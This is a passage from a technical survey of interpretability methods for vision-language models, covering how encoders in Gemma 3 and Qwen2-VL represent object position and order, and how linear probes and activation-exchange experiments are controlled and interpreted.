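Only the offset n − m remains, so a patch can take different amounts from neighbours on its left and right, but it has no access to its own coordinate.

A rotary encoder can't represent an object's position until after its first attention layer, and even then only if the image varies. On a blank image, every patch contributes the same vector to attention. Attention averages these vectors with weights that sum to one, so its output is that same vector. The patches stay identical through every layer, and the encoder can't distinguish the left of a blank wall from the right. Gemma 3's encoder can, because its position vectors differ from the start. In a picture with squares, a rotary encoder can work out where a patch lies relative to them, and the edges of the grid can give it indirect information about absolute position. The probe scores at layer 0, at chance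 in Qwen2-VL and perfect in Gemma 3, fit these predictions.

Order among objects has a different limit. Before any attention, a patch's vector covers only its own pixels and perhaps its coordinates, so it can't reflect whether another square lies to its left. This holds for both designs:

| Encoder | Earliest point that can hold a patch's place | Earliest point that can hold order among objects |
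|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: learned vectors added at the input | before the first layer | after the first attention layer |
| Qwen2-VL: rotary embeddings inside attention | after the first attention layer, if the picture isn't uniform | after the first attention layer |
| Qwen3-VL: both | before the first layer | after the first attention layer |

The last row follows from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, which describes an encoder that combines rotary position embeddings with absolute position embeddings resized to fit the image. The rows give only the earliest point at which the feature could form. One attention layer may not be enough to rank three squares, and a model may rank them much later.

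### Other ways into the backbone

The backbone has its own source of position information. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that the scheme introduced in Qwen2-VL gives each visual token separate height and width numbers, which the backbone uses in its rotary embeddings. So the backbone could compute the order of the squares even if the encoder's vectors contained no position information. Causal attention wouldn't prevent this. If the tokens run row by row, those in the top row of a square come after the corresponding tokens of every square to its left, so at those tokens the backbone can count the squares to the left, though not those to the right.

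DeepStack gives the picture itself further entrances besides the projector's output, X. In Qwen3-VL, three extra sets of visual vectors, S₁, S₂ and S₃, join the visual tokens after the first three backbone layers, L₁, L₂ and L₃:

H₁ = L₁(X) + S₁

H₂ = L₂(H₁) + S₂

H₃ = L₃(H₂) + S₃

Qwen3-VL takes these vectors from three intermediate levels of its encoder, each with its own projector. *DeepStack* (2024), the paper that introduced the design, took them from higher-resolution crops.

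If an experimenter swaps only X between two runs and the answer doesn't change, the encoder may still have formed the feature, because S₁, S₂ and S₃ still come from the original picture. Cui and colleagues give this explanation for such a null result in Qwen3-VL. S₁, S₂ and S₃ could also carry a feature to the backbone that the encoder forms halfway through and loses by its last layer. But no new visual input arrives after the third layer, so if order is truly absent from all the visual tokens at that point and present later, the backbone must have computed it.

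### Possible routes and the routes a model uses

A model's architecture can rule out some sites where a feature might be formed, but it can't show which of the remaining sites forms it. For the order of the squares, the attention layers of both the encoder and the backbone remain possible.

A route that the architecture allows may still matter little. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) shuffled LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens before they entered the backbone, and accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks fell by only 0.2 to 2.74 percentage points. In experiments by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, however, the same kind of shuffle almost eliminated LLaVA's ability to draw a box around an object. The tasks probably explain the difference. When Qi and colleagues retrained the model with all the visual tokens averaged into one, accuracy on three of the four benchmarks fell by at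 most 8.5%, so the benchmarks require little spatial detail.

Models wired the same way can also rely on different entrances. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* reports a test where one object in a photograph was red at some entrances and blue at the others. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring the object only at the later entrances changed 63% of answers about its colour, while recolouring it only at the main entrance changed 5%. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, recolouring it only at the main entrance changed 65% to 74% of answers, and recolouring it only at the later ones changed none.

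Even in a single model, the balance between entrances depends on the input. When the later entrances of Qwen3-VL-32B received stripes in a conflicting direction, 20% of answers matched those stripes if the main picture was sharp and 81% if it was slightly blurred. The blur alone caused no errors. These tests concern colour and stripes, so they don't show which entrance supplies the order of objects.

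## Probing earlier layers for the feature

Given the wiring, a model could form the order of the squares at many different layers. Linear probes are the easiest way to narrow these down because they need only labelled pictures and the model's internal vectors. But a probe learns whatever predicts the label in its training pictures, which may be simpler than the feature the researcher had in mind.

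### The procedure

A researcher first chooses a label, such as whether a square is on the left, in the middle or on the right of the row. The model then processes a set of pictures, and the researcher saves its vectors at each site of interest, for example at the patches that cover a square after layer 5 of the encoder. At each layer, a new probe learns a matrix W and a vector b that turn a saved vector h into one score per label:

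scores = W h + b

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher then measures accuracy on pictures that weren't used to train the probe and looks for the layers over which accuracy rises.

The training and test data have to come from different pictures. Each square covers 16 patches in Qwen2-VL's encoder, and neighbouring patches of a plain red square have similar vectors. If a researcher split the patches at random, the test set would contain near-copies of the training data.

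How the test pictures differ from the training pictures also matters. Cui and colleagues used six colours, which can fill three places in 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways if no colour repeats. They trained on 90 colour arrangements and tested on 30, which would account for all 120. Their test therefore shows whether a probe works for new colour arrangements, but not for new places, sizes or numbers of squares.

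A split like this can even push accuracy below chance. Every colour appears equally often in every place across all 120 arrangements, so if red is on the left in more than its share of the training pictures, it is on the left in less than its share of the test pictures. A probe that learns this imbalance does worse than guessing on the test pictures. This may be why the probe at layer 0 of Qwen2-VL's encoder, where the vectors reflect colour but not position, scored 29.4%, below the chance level of 33.3%.

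### Controls on the probe

A probe's high score can reflect its capacity to learn the task as well as the model's representation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the controls that researchers have developed for this problem, mostly for language models.

One precaution is to limit the probe's capacity, the range of functions it can learn, so that it can't compute the order itself. The probe's input also matters. A linear probe on a single patch has no access to the other patches, so it can only find information about them that the encoder has already put in that patch's vector. Belinkov also describes a measure by Voita and Titov that accounts for both accuracy and complexity by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

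Another risk is that the probe memorizes its training data. Hewitt and Liang measured this in 2019 with a control task, which gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Nothing in the model's training could have prepared it for these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing which word has which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

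selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

According to Belinkov, linear probes tend to have high selectivity and non-linear ones low selectivity, even where both are accurate. He adds that it is less clear how to apply selectivity beyond properties of single words. For the squares, for example, the closest equivalent would assign a random label to each colour, but with only six colours even a linear probe could learn the labels. Selectivity would then be low whether or not the encoder represented order.

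An easier control is to shuffle the labels among the examples and repeat the whole procedure. Accuracy on new examples should then fall to about chance, and whatever accuracy remains is the baseline for the real score. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) used this control with a text-only language model. A linear probe had to identify which of 20 languages a passage was in, so guessing would give 5%. With shuffled labels, accuracy reached 9%. With the correct labels, it was between 57.5% and 80.8%, depending on what the prompt asked the model to do. The probe's success was real, but comparing its accuracy with 5% instead of 9% would have overstated it.

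Probing an untrained copy of the network shows how much the architecture provides by itself. In an untrained copy of Gemma 3, the position vectors at the encoder's input would be random but still different from one another. The three squares cover 147 patches of Gemma's grid, and because Gemma's vectors have more than 147 dimensions, a linear probe can sort 147 random ones into any three groups. A perfect score at layer 0 therefore needn't reflect anything the encoder learned.

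### What the encoder probes found

Cui and colleagues trained a probe at each encoder layer on the patches of the squares, then also applied it to the rest of the picture. The table gives each probe's accuracy on the squares in the 30 test pictures. It also gives the average probability the probe assigns to a square's label on the blank patches directly above and below that square, and on all patches outside its column.

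| Encoder layer | Gemma 3: accuracy | Gemma 3: same column | Gemma 3: elsewhere | Qwen2-VL: accuracy | Qwen2-VL: same column | Qwen2-VL: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 29.4% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.24 | 91.3% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.23 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.25 |

At layer 0 of Gemma 3, the probe labels a blank patch above the left-hand square "left" with a probability of about 0.90. No attention has been applied yet, so the probe must be reading the column from the patch's position vector.

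In Qwen2-VL, the probes' response in the blank patches develops over the same layers as their accuracy on the squares. Cui and colleagues suggest that this happens because the encoder's rotary embeddings make patches in the same column as a square attend to it in a similar way, which spreads information about position along the column. When the squares lay on a diagonal, the probes at the backbone's input again scored 100%, and their response spread along diagonal bands.

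The probe has no label for background, so it must divide its probability among the three positions on every patch, including blank ones. A high value on a blank patch means that the patch's vector resembles a square's along the directions the probe uses, not that the encoder has assigned the patch to that square.

For Qwen2-VL, these results come close to the first condition for an origin, but what the label stands for is less certain.

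### Column number or order

In a fixed layout, a probe can get the label from the column number alone. Suppose the squares start in columns 2, 6 and 10 of a 12-column grid, as in the invented models A and B, and let c be the column number. A linear probe could use these scores:

left: 0

middle: c − 4.5

right: 2c − 13

"Left" has the highest score in column 2. "Middle" scores highest in column 6, with 1.5 against 0 and −1, and "right" scores highest in column 10, with 7 against 5.5 and 0. The probe is 100% accurate, but it uses only the column and would do just as well if the other two squares were missing. In model B, the backbone doesn't form the rank until layer 10, yet this probe would already succeed at the encoder's output. A researcher who took its score as evidence of order would wrongly conclude that the encoder forms the rank.

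To separate the two features, Cui and colleagues drew the row in two layouts, one shifted to the left and one to the right, so that they shared one place:

| Layout | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted left | left | middle | right | – | – |
| Shifted right | – | – | left | middle | right |

A square in place 3 has the same coordinates in both layouts but a different label. The researchers trained one set of probes on both layouts together. They trained another set on the left-shifted layout only and tested it on the right-shifted one.

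| Encoder layer | Gemma 3: trained on both | Qwen2-VL: trained on both | Gemma 3: trained on one, tested on the other | Qwen2-VL: trained on one, tested on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8% | 22.6% | 0% | 17% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 81.3% | 1% | 48% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2% | 49% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 10% | 36% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 99.2% | 8% | 59% |
| 25 | 94.7% | 98.4% | 9% | 60% |
| 30 | – | 99.9% | – | 33% |

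For the probes trained on both layouts, even a fairly high score can come from location alone. A probe that knows only the place can label places 1, 2, 4 and 5 correctly. At place 3 it has to give the same answer in both layouts, so it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy can therefore reach 5/6, or 83.3%. More generally, let A be the overall accuracy, a the average accuracy at the four unshared places, and b the accuracy at place 3. Then

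A = (4a + 2b) / 6

and since a can't exceed 1, b must be at least 3A − 2.

Gemma's 80.8% accuracy at layer 0 is therefore not evidence of order information, as expected from its architecture. By layer 5, its accuracy at place 3 must be at least 77%, well above the 50% that location alone allows. Qwen2-VL's 81.3% at layer 5 can still be reached without order information, but by layer 10 its accuracy at place 3 must be at least 99.7%. In Cui and colleagues' plots, the probability of the correct label at place 3 also rose with depth in both models. This is good evidence that a linear probe can read more than location from both encoders, by layer 5 in Gemma and by layer 10 in Qwen2-VL.

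The information the probe reads may still not be a general code for rank. With only two layouts, a probe can get every answer right from a square's place and whether the whole row is shifted left or right. For example, it could add a small bonus to the score for "right" whenever the row is shifted left, which would correct its answer at place 3 without changing its answers elsewhere. Information about the row must have reached the patch through attention, so the patch's representation does reflect the other squares. But a general code for rank should also work when the spacing changes or a fourth square is added, and two layouts can't test that.

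The probes trained on a single layout failed on the other one, although nearly all were perfect on their training pictures. The encoder may still represent order. Within one layout, column and order predict the label equally well, so training doesn't favour order. The failure does show that the vectors contain location in an easily used form, because a probe trained on vectors that held only order would have transferred perfectly. Gemma's probes did worse than the simple column rule above, which would call every square in the new layout "right" and so score 33%. They probably learned the vectors of particular places instead of a smooth scale from left to right.

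The encoders therefore provide both location and something close to order. Probing can't show which of these the language model uses. Finding that out requires swapping vectors between images.

Photographs weaken the confound but don't remove it. Cui and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2-VL-2B's visual tokens to tell the left-hand from the right-hand object in photographs, and it was correct on 89.1% of held-out examples. If two objects were placed independently at random across the picture, calling an object "left" whenever it was in the left half would be correct 75% of the time. This rule would do even better on photographs with an obvious left-right relation, so 89.1% is only modest evidence of order. A similar probe for horizontal relations labelled 60% of vertically arranged objects correctly when "left" was counted as "above" and "right" as "below". Guessing would give 50%, so most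 of what the probe learned was specific to the horizontal axis.

### Information that models hold but do not use

Even a carefully controlled probe shows only that a feature is present. Belinkov describes work with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property couldn't help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the models' vectors.

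The multimodal evidence on this point comes from images. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) introduced BlindTest in *Vision language models are blind*. It is a set of simple tasks, such as deciding whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross. For two small models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and Phi-3.5-vision, they averaged the encoder's patch vectors over each picture and trained a linear classifier for each of these two tasks. The classifiers were at least 99.47% accurate just before the projector and at least 99.58% just after it. The models answered 73% and 84% of the circle questions correctly, but only 33% and 38% of the line questions, which had three possible answers, so guessing would give 33%.

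The probes probably didn't succeed by memorizing, because classifiers trained only on circles that were very close together also worked perfectly on circles farther apart. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that the language models have the information they need but fail to turn it into the right words. The first part is well supported. But the circle classifier was trained on 8,880 labelled pictures of exactly this task and the model wasn't, so the vectors may contain the answer in a direction that no later layer uses.

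In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in the backbone's key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier positions so that later ones can attend to them. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the cached image values supported tasks such as separating an object from its background (best in layers 14 and 15) and matching points between photographs (best in layers 7 to 10). The best values matched 46.1% of points correctly, compared with 36.9% for the vectors that enter the backbone.

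Liu and colleagues infer that the language model refines the visual information it receives. However, they compared the best result from all the backbone's heads and layers with the result from a single site, so some of the difference may come from having more candidates to choose from.

They also compared the model's answers with answers derived from its image values. For a question about art style, for example, they averaged the values over each picture and chose the option with the most similar average. They report how often the values gave the right answer and the model gave the wrong one. Random guesses would also sometimes be right on those questions, so the last column below adds the share expected from guessing, with four options for matching points and two for the other tasks. All figures are percentages of all questions.

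| Task | Model wrong | Model wrong, values right | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points | 64.0% | 7.5% | 16.0% |
| Art style | 46.2% | 33.3% | 23.1% |
| Visual similarity | 20.7% | 18.5% | 10.4% |

The results for art style and visual similarity support the claim that the model holds information it doesn't use. The result for matching points does not support it, because the values corrected fewer wrong answers than guessing would have.

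In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated when such gaps arise. They marked a point in one photograph and asked models which of four marked points in another photograph corresponded to it. Some points had names, such as a bicycle's pedal, while others didn't, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. To measure what the model represents, they compared the marked regions' vectors directly and chose the most similar pair. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this method scored 68.6% for named points, only slightly more than the model's best answers, at 65.3%. For unnamed points, it scored 61.6%, compared with 47.9% for the answers.

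The difference was larger for shapes. Qwen3-VL-2B matched randomly drawn squiggles correctly 29.0% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while comparing its vectors gave the correct match 74.2% of the time. Shahgir and colleagues argue that the models tend to name what is in the images and compare the names, which fails when something has no name.

This method has no trained weights, so it can't learn the task from labelled examples as the BlindTest classifiers did. The researchers chose the best layer, but that can't have inflated the scores on the photographs much, because there were over 11,000 questions of each kind. They also told the method which regions to compare, whereas the model had to find the marks in the pictures. The method had this advantage for both named and unnamed points, so comparing the gaps for the two kinds of point is more informative than looking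 at either gap alone.

### Readouts and answers

It is tempting to conclude from such gaps that information disappears somewhere between the probed layer and the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a simple counterexample. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model's last internal state be Z itself. The model computes two scores from this state:

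score for answer 0: 0

score for answer 1: Z − 2

The score for answer 1 is −2 or −1, depending on Z, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the internal state gives the right answer every time the model is wrong. But the score for answer 1 still reveals Z, so the errors come from a bias towards answering 0 rather than from lost information.

The same could be true of a vision-language model that usually says "no" when someone asks whether two circles overlap. To find out, a researcher would have to train one decoder on the internal state and another on the model's scores for the possible answers, then compare them. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, a text model that had to recall which task belonged to which name. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the decoder for the internal state did not detectably outperform the one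 for the scores. This shows that a probe's success on wrong answers is not enough to locate a fault. It can't show that the scores preserve everything, because the test was small and neither decoder was very accurate on these questions.

Even an intervention can mislead if the researcher measures its effect on a readout instead of the answer. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B, another text model, a passage in one language and a table that assigned a symbol to each of four languages, and asked it for the symbol for the passage's language. He then replaced internal vectors at layer 39 with those from a run on a passage in a different language. He used a Jacobian lens to see which language the altered vectors indicated. The lens applies an average linear approximation of the remaining layers and shows which words the result favours, so it requires no trained probe.

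Mazaheri tried this with the whole residual stream, the output of the attention layer and the output of a single attention head. All three replacements moved the lens readings towards the other language by amounts within 12% of one another. Replacing the residual stream changed the answer to the other language's symbol in 29 of 80 cases, while replacing the attention output did so in one and replacing the single head's output in none. Replacing the attention output still shifted the model's preference between the symbols, about a seventh as far as replacing the stream did. The lens readings did not distinguish the residual stream from the other two components, even though only replacing the stream often changed the answer.

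## Exchanging activations between two inputs

An interchange intervention can show whether the language model uses the location or order information that probes decode from the encoder. How to interpret the result depends on which inputs the researcher pairs, how much of the picture the exchange covers, and its direction.

### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise choosing two inputs that differ in one key respect. If x is the input of the clean run, x′ that of the counterfactual run and h_s the vectors at site s, the altered output is

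ŷ = f(x; h_s ← h_s(x′))

Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and for several groups of tokens.

Exchanging activations can only reveal sites that process a difference between the two inputs. For example, if one prompt is "The Colosseum is in", an exchange with a prompt about the Louvre shows where the model processes the landmark, while an exchange with an Italian translation shows where it processes the language. If the inputs are two pictures with the same coloured squares in opposite orders, the exchange shows where the model processes each colour's position. It reveals nothing about how the model recognizes a square, since the model does that in both runs.

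The direction of the exchange also matters. A corrupting exchange copies vectors from the counterfactual run into the run under study, and tests whether the original vectors were necessary for its answer. A restoring exchange copies vectors the other way, and tests whether they are sufficient to bring that answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. Suppose two sites both supply the order of the squares. If the later layers need both sites, corrupting either one changes the answer, but restoring only one has no effect. If either site is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other is still intact.

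The metric can also change the conclusion. Cui and colleagues report the average probability of the answer that the exchange should produce. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the raw scores of two answers, because adding 2 to an answer's score may raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Counting how often the answer changes is cruder still, because a site that moves the model most of the way to a different answer counts as having no effect. The score difference can mislead in a restoring exchange, where the altered run starts out favouring the wrong answer, so damage that only makes the model less certain looks like partial recovery.

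### Squares, strips and the size of the exchange

In the main test by Cui and colleagues, the clean picture shows a red, a green and a blue square from left to right, and the question asks which colour is to the left of green. The counterfactual picture swaps red and blue. The test replaces the vectors in the clean picture's left-hand region with those from the counterfactual picture's right-hand region, and the vectors in its right-hand region with those from the counterfactual picture's left-hand region. Each region therefore keeps its colour, but its new vectors were computed for the opposite side. If the backbone uses the position information in these vectors, the answer should switch from red to blue.

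The visual tokens keep their own row and column numbers in the backbone, so exchanging activations at the backbone's input makes the position information in the encoder's vectors conflict with the tokens' actual positions. A switch to blue means that the encoder's position information overrides the row and column numbers.

The researchers ran the test on 100 pairs of pictures with Qwen2-VL-7B. Exchanging only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer at any layer. Exchanging the tokens for both the squares and the strips of background around them changed the answer to blue, both at the projected embeddings and at every backbone layer up to about layer 24. The effect ends there because the information about order and colour needed for the answer has already reached the final token.

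The strip result is also more stable than the result for squares alone. The researchers compared estimates from 50 and 100 pairs in 14 combinations of picture type and direction. The largest effect on the answer probabilities typically changed by 0.005 between the two sample sizes for strips, and by 0.044 for squares alone.

The two exchanges differ greatly in size. The two outer squares cover eight visual tokens. Each strip is four tokens wide on a 12 by 12 grid, so if the strips run from top to bottom, two of them cover 96 of the 144 tokens, or two thirds of the picture. The result in Gemma 3 makes it less likely that the answer switches simply because the exchange replaces so much of the picture. Gemma 3's strips are only as wide as its squares and cover just over a third of the tokens, yet exchanging them also switched the answer for horizontal rows.

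The result also holds for diagonal bands, not just strips along the grid's rows or columns. When the squares lay on a diagonal, exchanging diagonal bands at layers up to about 20 switched Qwen2-VL's answer, while exchanging the squares alone had only a weak effect.

Exchanging only a few tokens can miss information spread over many. Suppose the later layers average the evidence about position over the 48 tokens of a strip, four of which belong to the square. If an experimenter exchanges only those four, the other 44 still carry evidence for the original side, and the answer stays the same. A researcher who had tested only the squares might have concluded that the encoder's position information plays no part in the answer. A null result applies only to the tokens exchanged, with all the others intact. The positive result from exchanging strips doesn't show whether the background alone would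 be enough, because the strips include the squares.

Song and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to restore the original answer after two objects had swapped places. Copying only the visual tokens inside the objects' boxes restored it less often than copying the rows or columns through the objects, and copying all the visual tokens worked best.

Another study looked for influential tokens one at a time. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, began with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They added noise to a picture, restored the vector of one image token at one layer, and measured how much of the lost score came back:

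Γ = (s_patched − s_corrupted) / (s_clean − s_corrupted)

Kumar S and colleagues then compared Γ with the overlap between the token's patch and a box around the object that the text described, such as "the lady with the blue shirt". Over 100 samples the correlation was 0.062. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.09 in six larger vision-language models, with either blur or diffusion-style noise. They conclude that a token can strongly affect the output without lying in the relevant part of the picture.

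This fits the strip result, but the measure of overlap exaggerates the mismatch. It divides the area shared by the patch and the box by the total area they cover, so a patch wholly inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 0.05. The researchers' example, a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, could be well inside the object. The highly ranked tokens with no overlap at all are better evidence of a mismatch. Noise also changes everything in the picture at once, so a token may recover the score by restoring something other than the object. Heimersheim and Nanda add that noise experiments are very sensitive to the amount of noise. The study, which describes its evidence as preliminary, supports the advice to test areas outside the object but does little to show what those areas hold.

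### Sites that only carry the feature

An exchange can succeed at a site that did nothing to produce the feature. The extreme case is an exchange of a layer's complete state. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied a model that predicts a value for one row of a table from other rows whose values it has seen. In one task, the value to predict was a · b + c, where a, b and c were the entries in the row. The researchers altered the entries, ran the model, and replaced the whole state after one of its 18 layers with the state from the unaltered run. They measured recovery as

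Restore = (ŷ_patched − ŷ_corrupted) / (ŷ_clean − ŷ_corrupted)

Recovery was about 100% at every layer, but this follows from the design of the experiment. If the remaining layers compute the prediction g(H) from the state H alone, then inserting the clean state gives g(H_clean), which is the clean prediction. Recovery would therefore be complete at every layer, wherever the model did the multiplication. Gupta and colleagues take the result as consistent with a highly distributed representation, but it would be the same if the representation were not distributed.

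Exchanging single attention heads had much smaller effects. In a second task, where the value was the square of the sum of 50 entries, one of the model's three heads had its largest effect at layer 5, where it recovered 13.2% of the gap. The largest effects of the other two moved the prediction further from the clean one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that by those layers the two runs had diverged so much that inserting a clean output disrupted the altered computation. Any partial exchange carries this risk because it creates a mixture of states that the model would never produce by itself.

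A milder version of the same problem affects the strips. Exchanging strips in Qwen2-VL works at both layer 5 and layer 15 of the backbone, even if neither layer contributed anything, because the residual stream keeps the results of earlier computations. The point at which the exchange stops working shows when the final token has finished receiving information from the visual tokens. The earliest point at which it works is the latest possible origin, since whatever the answer depends on must already exist there in some form.

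Researchers can narrow the search by exchanging only what a component adds to the stream, such as the output of one attention head. This excludes what was already in the stream, but the component's output still reflects all the computation that led up to it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because the neuron computed that output when both words and the head's copy were present. Restoring only the head's output doesn't work, because the neuron also depends on "Peace". Corrupting each part in turn reveals the whole chain.

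For the squares, a head that only moves the rank from the visual tokens to the final token would therefore pass the test as easily as one that computes it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at the component's inputs. Path patching does this by letting an exchanged output affect only one chosen later component. It can distinguish a component that passes a signal on from one that only strengthens or weakens a signal travelling by another route. It can also test whether a component forms a feature. In model B, the invented model whose encoder supplies only column numbers, a researcher could change only the column numbers entering layer 10, then check the rank that comes out. If the rank changes although no rank went in, layer 10 has computed it, because a head that only copies a rank needs one among its inputs.

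### Sites that hold only the ingredients

The opposite error is placing the origin too early. A site can pass the test because it holds the information the model needs to compute a feature, even if the feature doesn't exist there yet. Exchanging the pixels of two squares would change the answer just as exchanging their vectors does, but no pixel represents the order of the squares.

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 on simple scatter plots with one to 16 points. The questions asked for the number of points, the coordinates of one point, the distance between two, the point with the highest or lowest value, or the average position. The researchers ran a model on two plots with the same question. At one layer of the vision encoder, they swapped the vectors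 between the two runs at every position where either plot had a point. The exchange succeeded if the model gave the correct answer for the other plot.

Exchanging activations at layer 0 succeeded every time, for all five kinds of question and all three models. The researchers point out that an exchange at this stage amounts to replacing the picture. Its success therefore doesn't show that distances and averages originate at the encoder's first site, and no vector can represent a distance between two points before the first attention layer.

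Deeper in the encoder, exchanging only the points' tokens became less effective relative to exchanging the whole layer, while the effect of exchanging the other tokens held steady or grew. Exchanging the whole layer always worked better than exchanging either group alone. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that information spreads from the points across the picture. The strips in Qwen2-VL fit this account, and both studies suggest that the right number of tokens to exchange grows with depth. Attention could spread the raw coordinates in the same way, so the decline at the points doesn't show that the encoder is computing distances.

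The same researchers used linear probes to find where the models go wrong. The probes recovered the points' coordinates from the encoders with 100% accuracy but did worse in the language models, especially LLaVA-OneVision's. Supplying the correct coordinates as text improved LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision on these questions. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore locate the main fault in the transfer of information from the encoder to the language model. The gain from correct coordinates is good evidence that these two models often fail to extract them. The drop in probe accuracy is weaker evidence about where the failure occurs, since the language model may hold the coordinates in a form that a linear probe can't read.

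The strip exchange described above can't show whether the vectors exchanged for the squares hold a rank or only a column number from which the backbone computes the rank. In model A, whose encoder supplies ranks, the exchange swaps ranks 1 and 3. In model B, it swaps the column numbers, and layer 10 then computes the opposite ranks. Both models therefore switch from red to blue.

A different pair of pictures distinguishes the two models. Suppose the clean picture has narrow squares in columns 2, 4 and 6, coloured red, green and blue, and the question asks for the leftmost. The counterfactual picture has the same squares in the same order in columns 8, 10 and 12. An experimenter copies only the red square's state from the counterfactual picture into the clean one. The red square's rank is 1 in both pictures, but its column number changes from 2 to 8.

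| Layer of the exchange | Red's inserted state in A | Output of A | Red's inserted state in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | rank 1 | red | column 8 | green |
| 10 and later | rank 1 | red | column 8, rank 1 | red |

Model A still answers red. If the exchange comes before layer 10, model B compares columns 8, 4 and 6, finds that green has the lowest number, and answers green. From layer 10 onwards, the inserted state already contains its rank, so B also answers red. B's output changes at the layer where it forms the rank.

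Cui and colleagues ran a mirrored version of this test on the encoder's output. For example, in a row of five places, the clean picture has red, green and blue squares in places 3, 4 and 5, and the question asks for the rightmost square, which is blue. The counterfactual picture has the squares in reverse order and further left, with blue, green and red in places 1, 2 and 3. The exchange gives the red and blue squares their strips from the counterfactual picture and leaves the green square's strip unchanged.

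| Square | Place before | Place after | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 3 | first | last |
| Green | 4 | 4 | middle | middle |
| Blue | 5 | 1 | last | first |

If the backbone uses order from the encoder, it should now answer red, the square marked as last. If it uses location, it should answer green, which has the highest place number.

Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3 gave both answers substantial probability, except with vertical rows in Gemma 3, where the exchange left the answer unchanged. Cui and colleagues conclude that the encoder forms both kinds of position information. Their layout probes also support this conclusion.

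The split is less decisive than a complete switch to red would have been, because a model that had only lost blue's position might also divide its answers between red and green. The averages also don't show whether the model was split between the two answers on every pair or followed order on some pairs and location on others. Still, a backbone that used location alone should have answered green, so the red answers are the best evidence from exchanges that the encoder itself supplies order. When the researchers removed the encoder's order information and repeated the test, only the order-based answer remained, which suggests that the backbone's own order information contains little about absolute location.

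This test covers only the encoder's final output. Finding the encoder layer that forms the order would require repeating the exchange at each layer inside the encoder, with strips wide enough to include information that has already spread.

### Following the change to a later representation

The exchanges so far record only the answer. Song and colleagues also measured what happened at an intermediate stage, the words for the two objects in the question. For each layer, they estimated a direction v that runs from "left" to "right" in the vectors at these words. As Kang and colleagues did for their spatial IDs, they first subtracted each object's average vector. They then compared objects on the two sides. The location score for a question is

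m = (h_target − h_reference) · v

Here h_target and h_reference are the adjusted vectors at the words for the target and the reference. The score rises as the model places the target further to the right of the reference.

The researchers then swapped the two objects in the picture and copied visual tokens from the swapped run into the original one. They recorded how far the score at later layers moved towards its value in the swapped run, and how often the swapped run's answer became the more likely one. The table shows averages over all the layers where they copied tokens.

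| Model | Score shift, all visual tokens | Score shift, objects and strips | Answers changed, all visual tokens | Answers changed, objects and strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 1.718 | 0.881 | 62.9% | 34.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 21.660 | 9.691 | 69.1% | 11.6% |
| Pixtral | 3.877 | 1.477 | 51.2% | 5.1% |

The averages include late layers, where exchanging visual tokens can no longer affect the answer because the model has already collected the information it needs from them. Averages of 51% to 69% could therefore reflect nearly complete success in the early layers. The score shifts aren't comparable between models, because the models' vectors differ in length.

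In Pixtral, exchanging the strips moved the location score 38% as far as exchanging all the visual tokens, but changed only a tenth as many answers. In InternVL3.5, the corresponding figures are 45% and 17%. The score shows that the strips supplied a good part of the location information in these two models, though usually not enough to change the answer. Judged by the answers alone, the strips would seem to have contributed almost nothing. The two measures roughly agree only in LLaVA-1.6, at 51% and 54%.

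Measuring the intermediate stage provides evidence that information passes from the visual tokens to the words and then to the answer. It doesn't prove that the answer changed because the words did, since the visual tokens could also have influenced the final token directly. To test this, an experimenter could exchange the visual tokens while keeping the vectors at the words fixed at their original values. If the answer then stayed the same, the visual tokens' influence on it would pass through the words.

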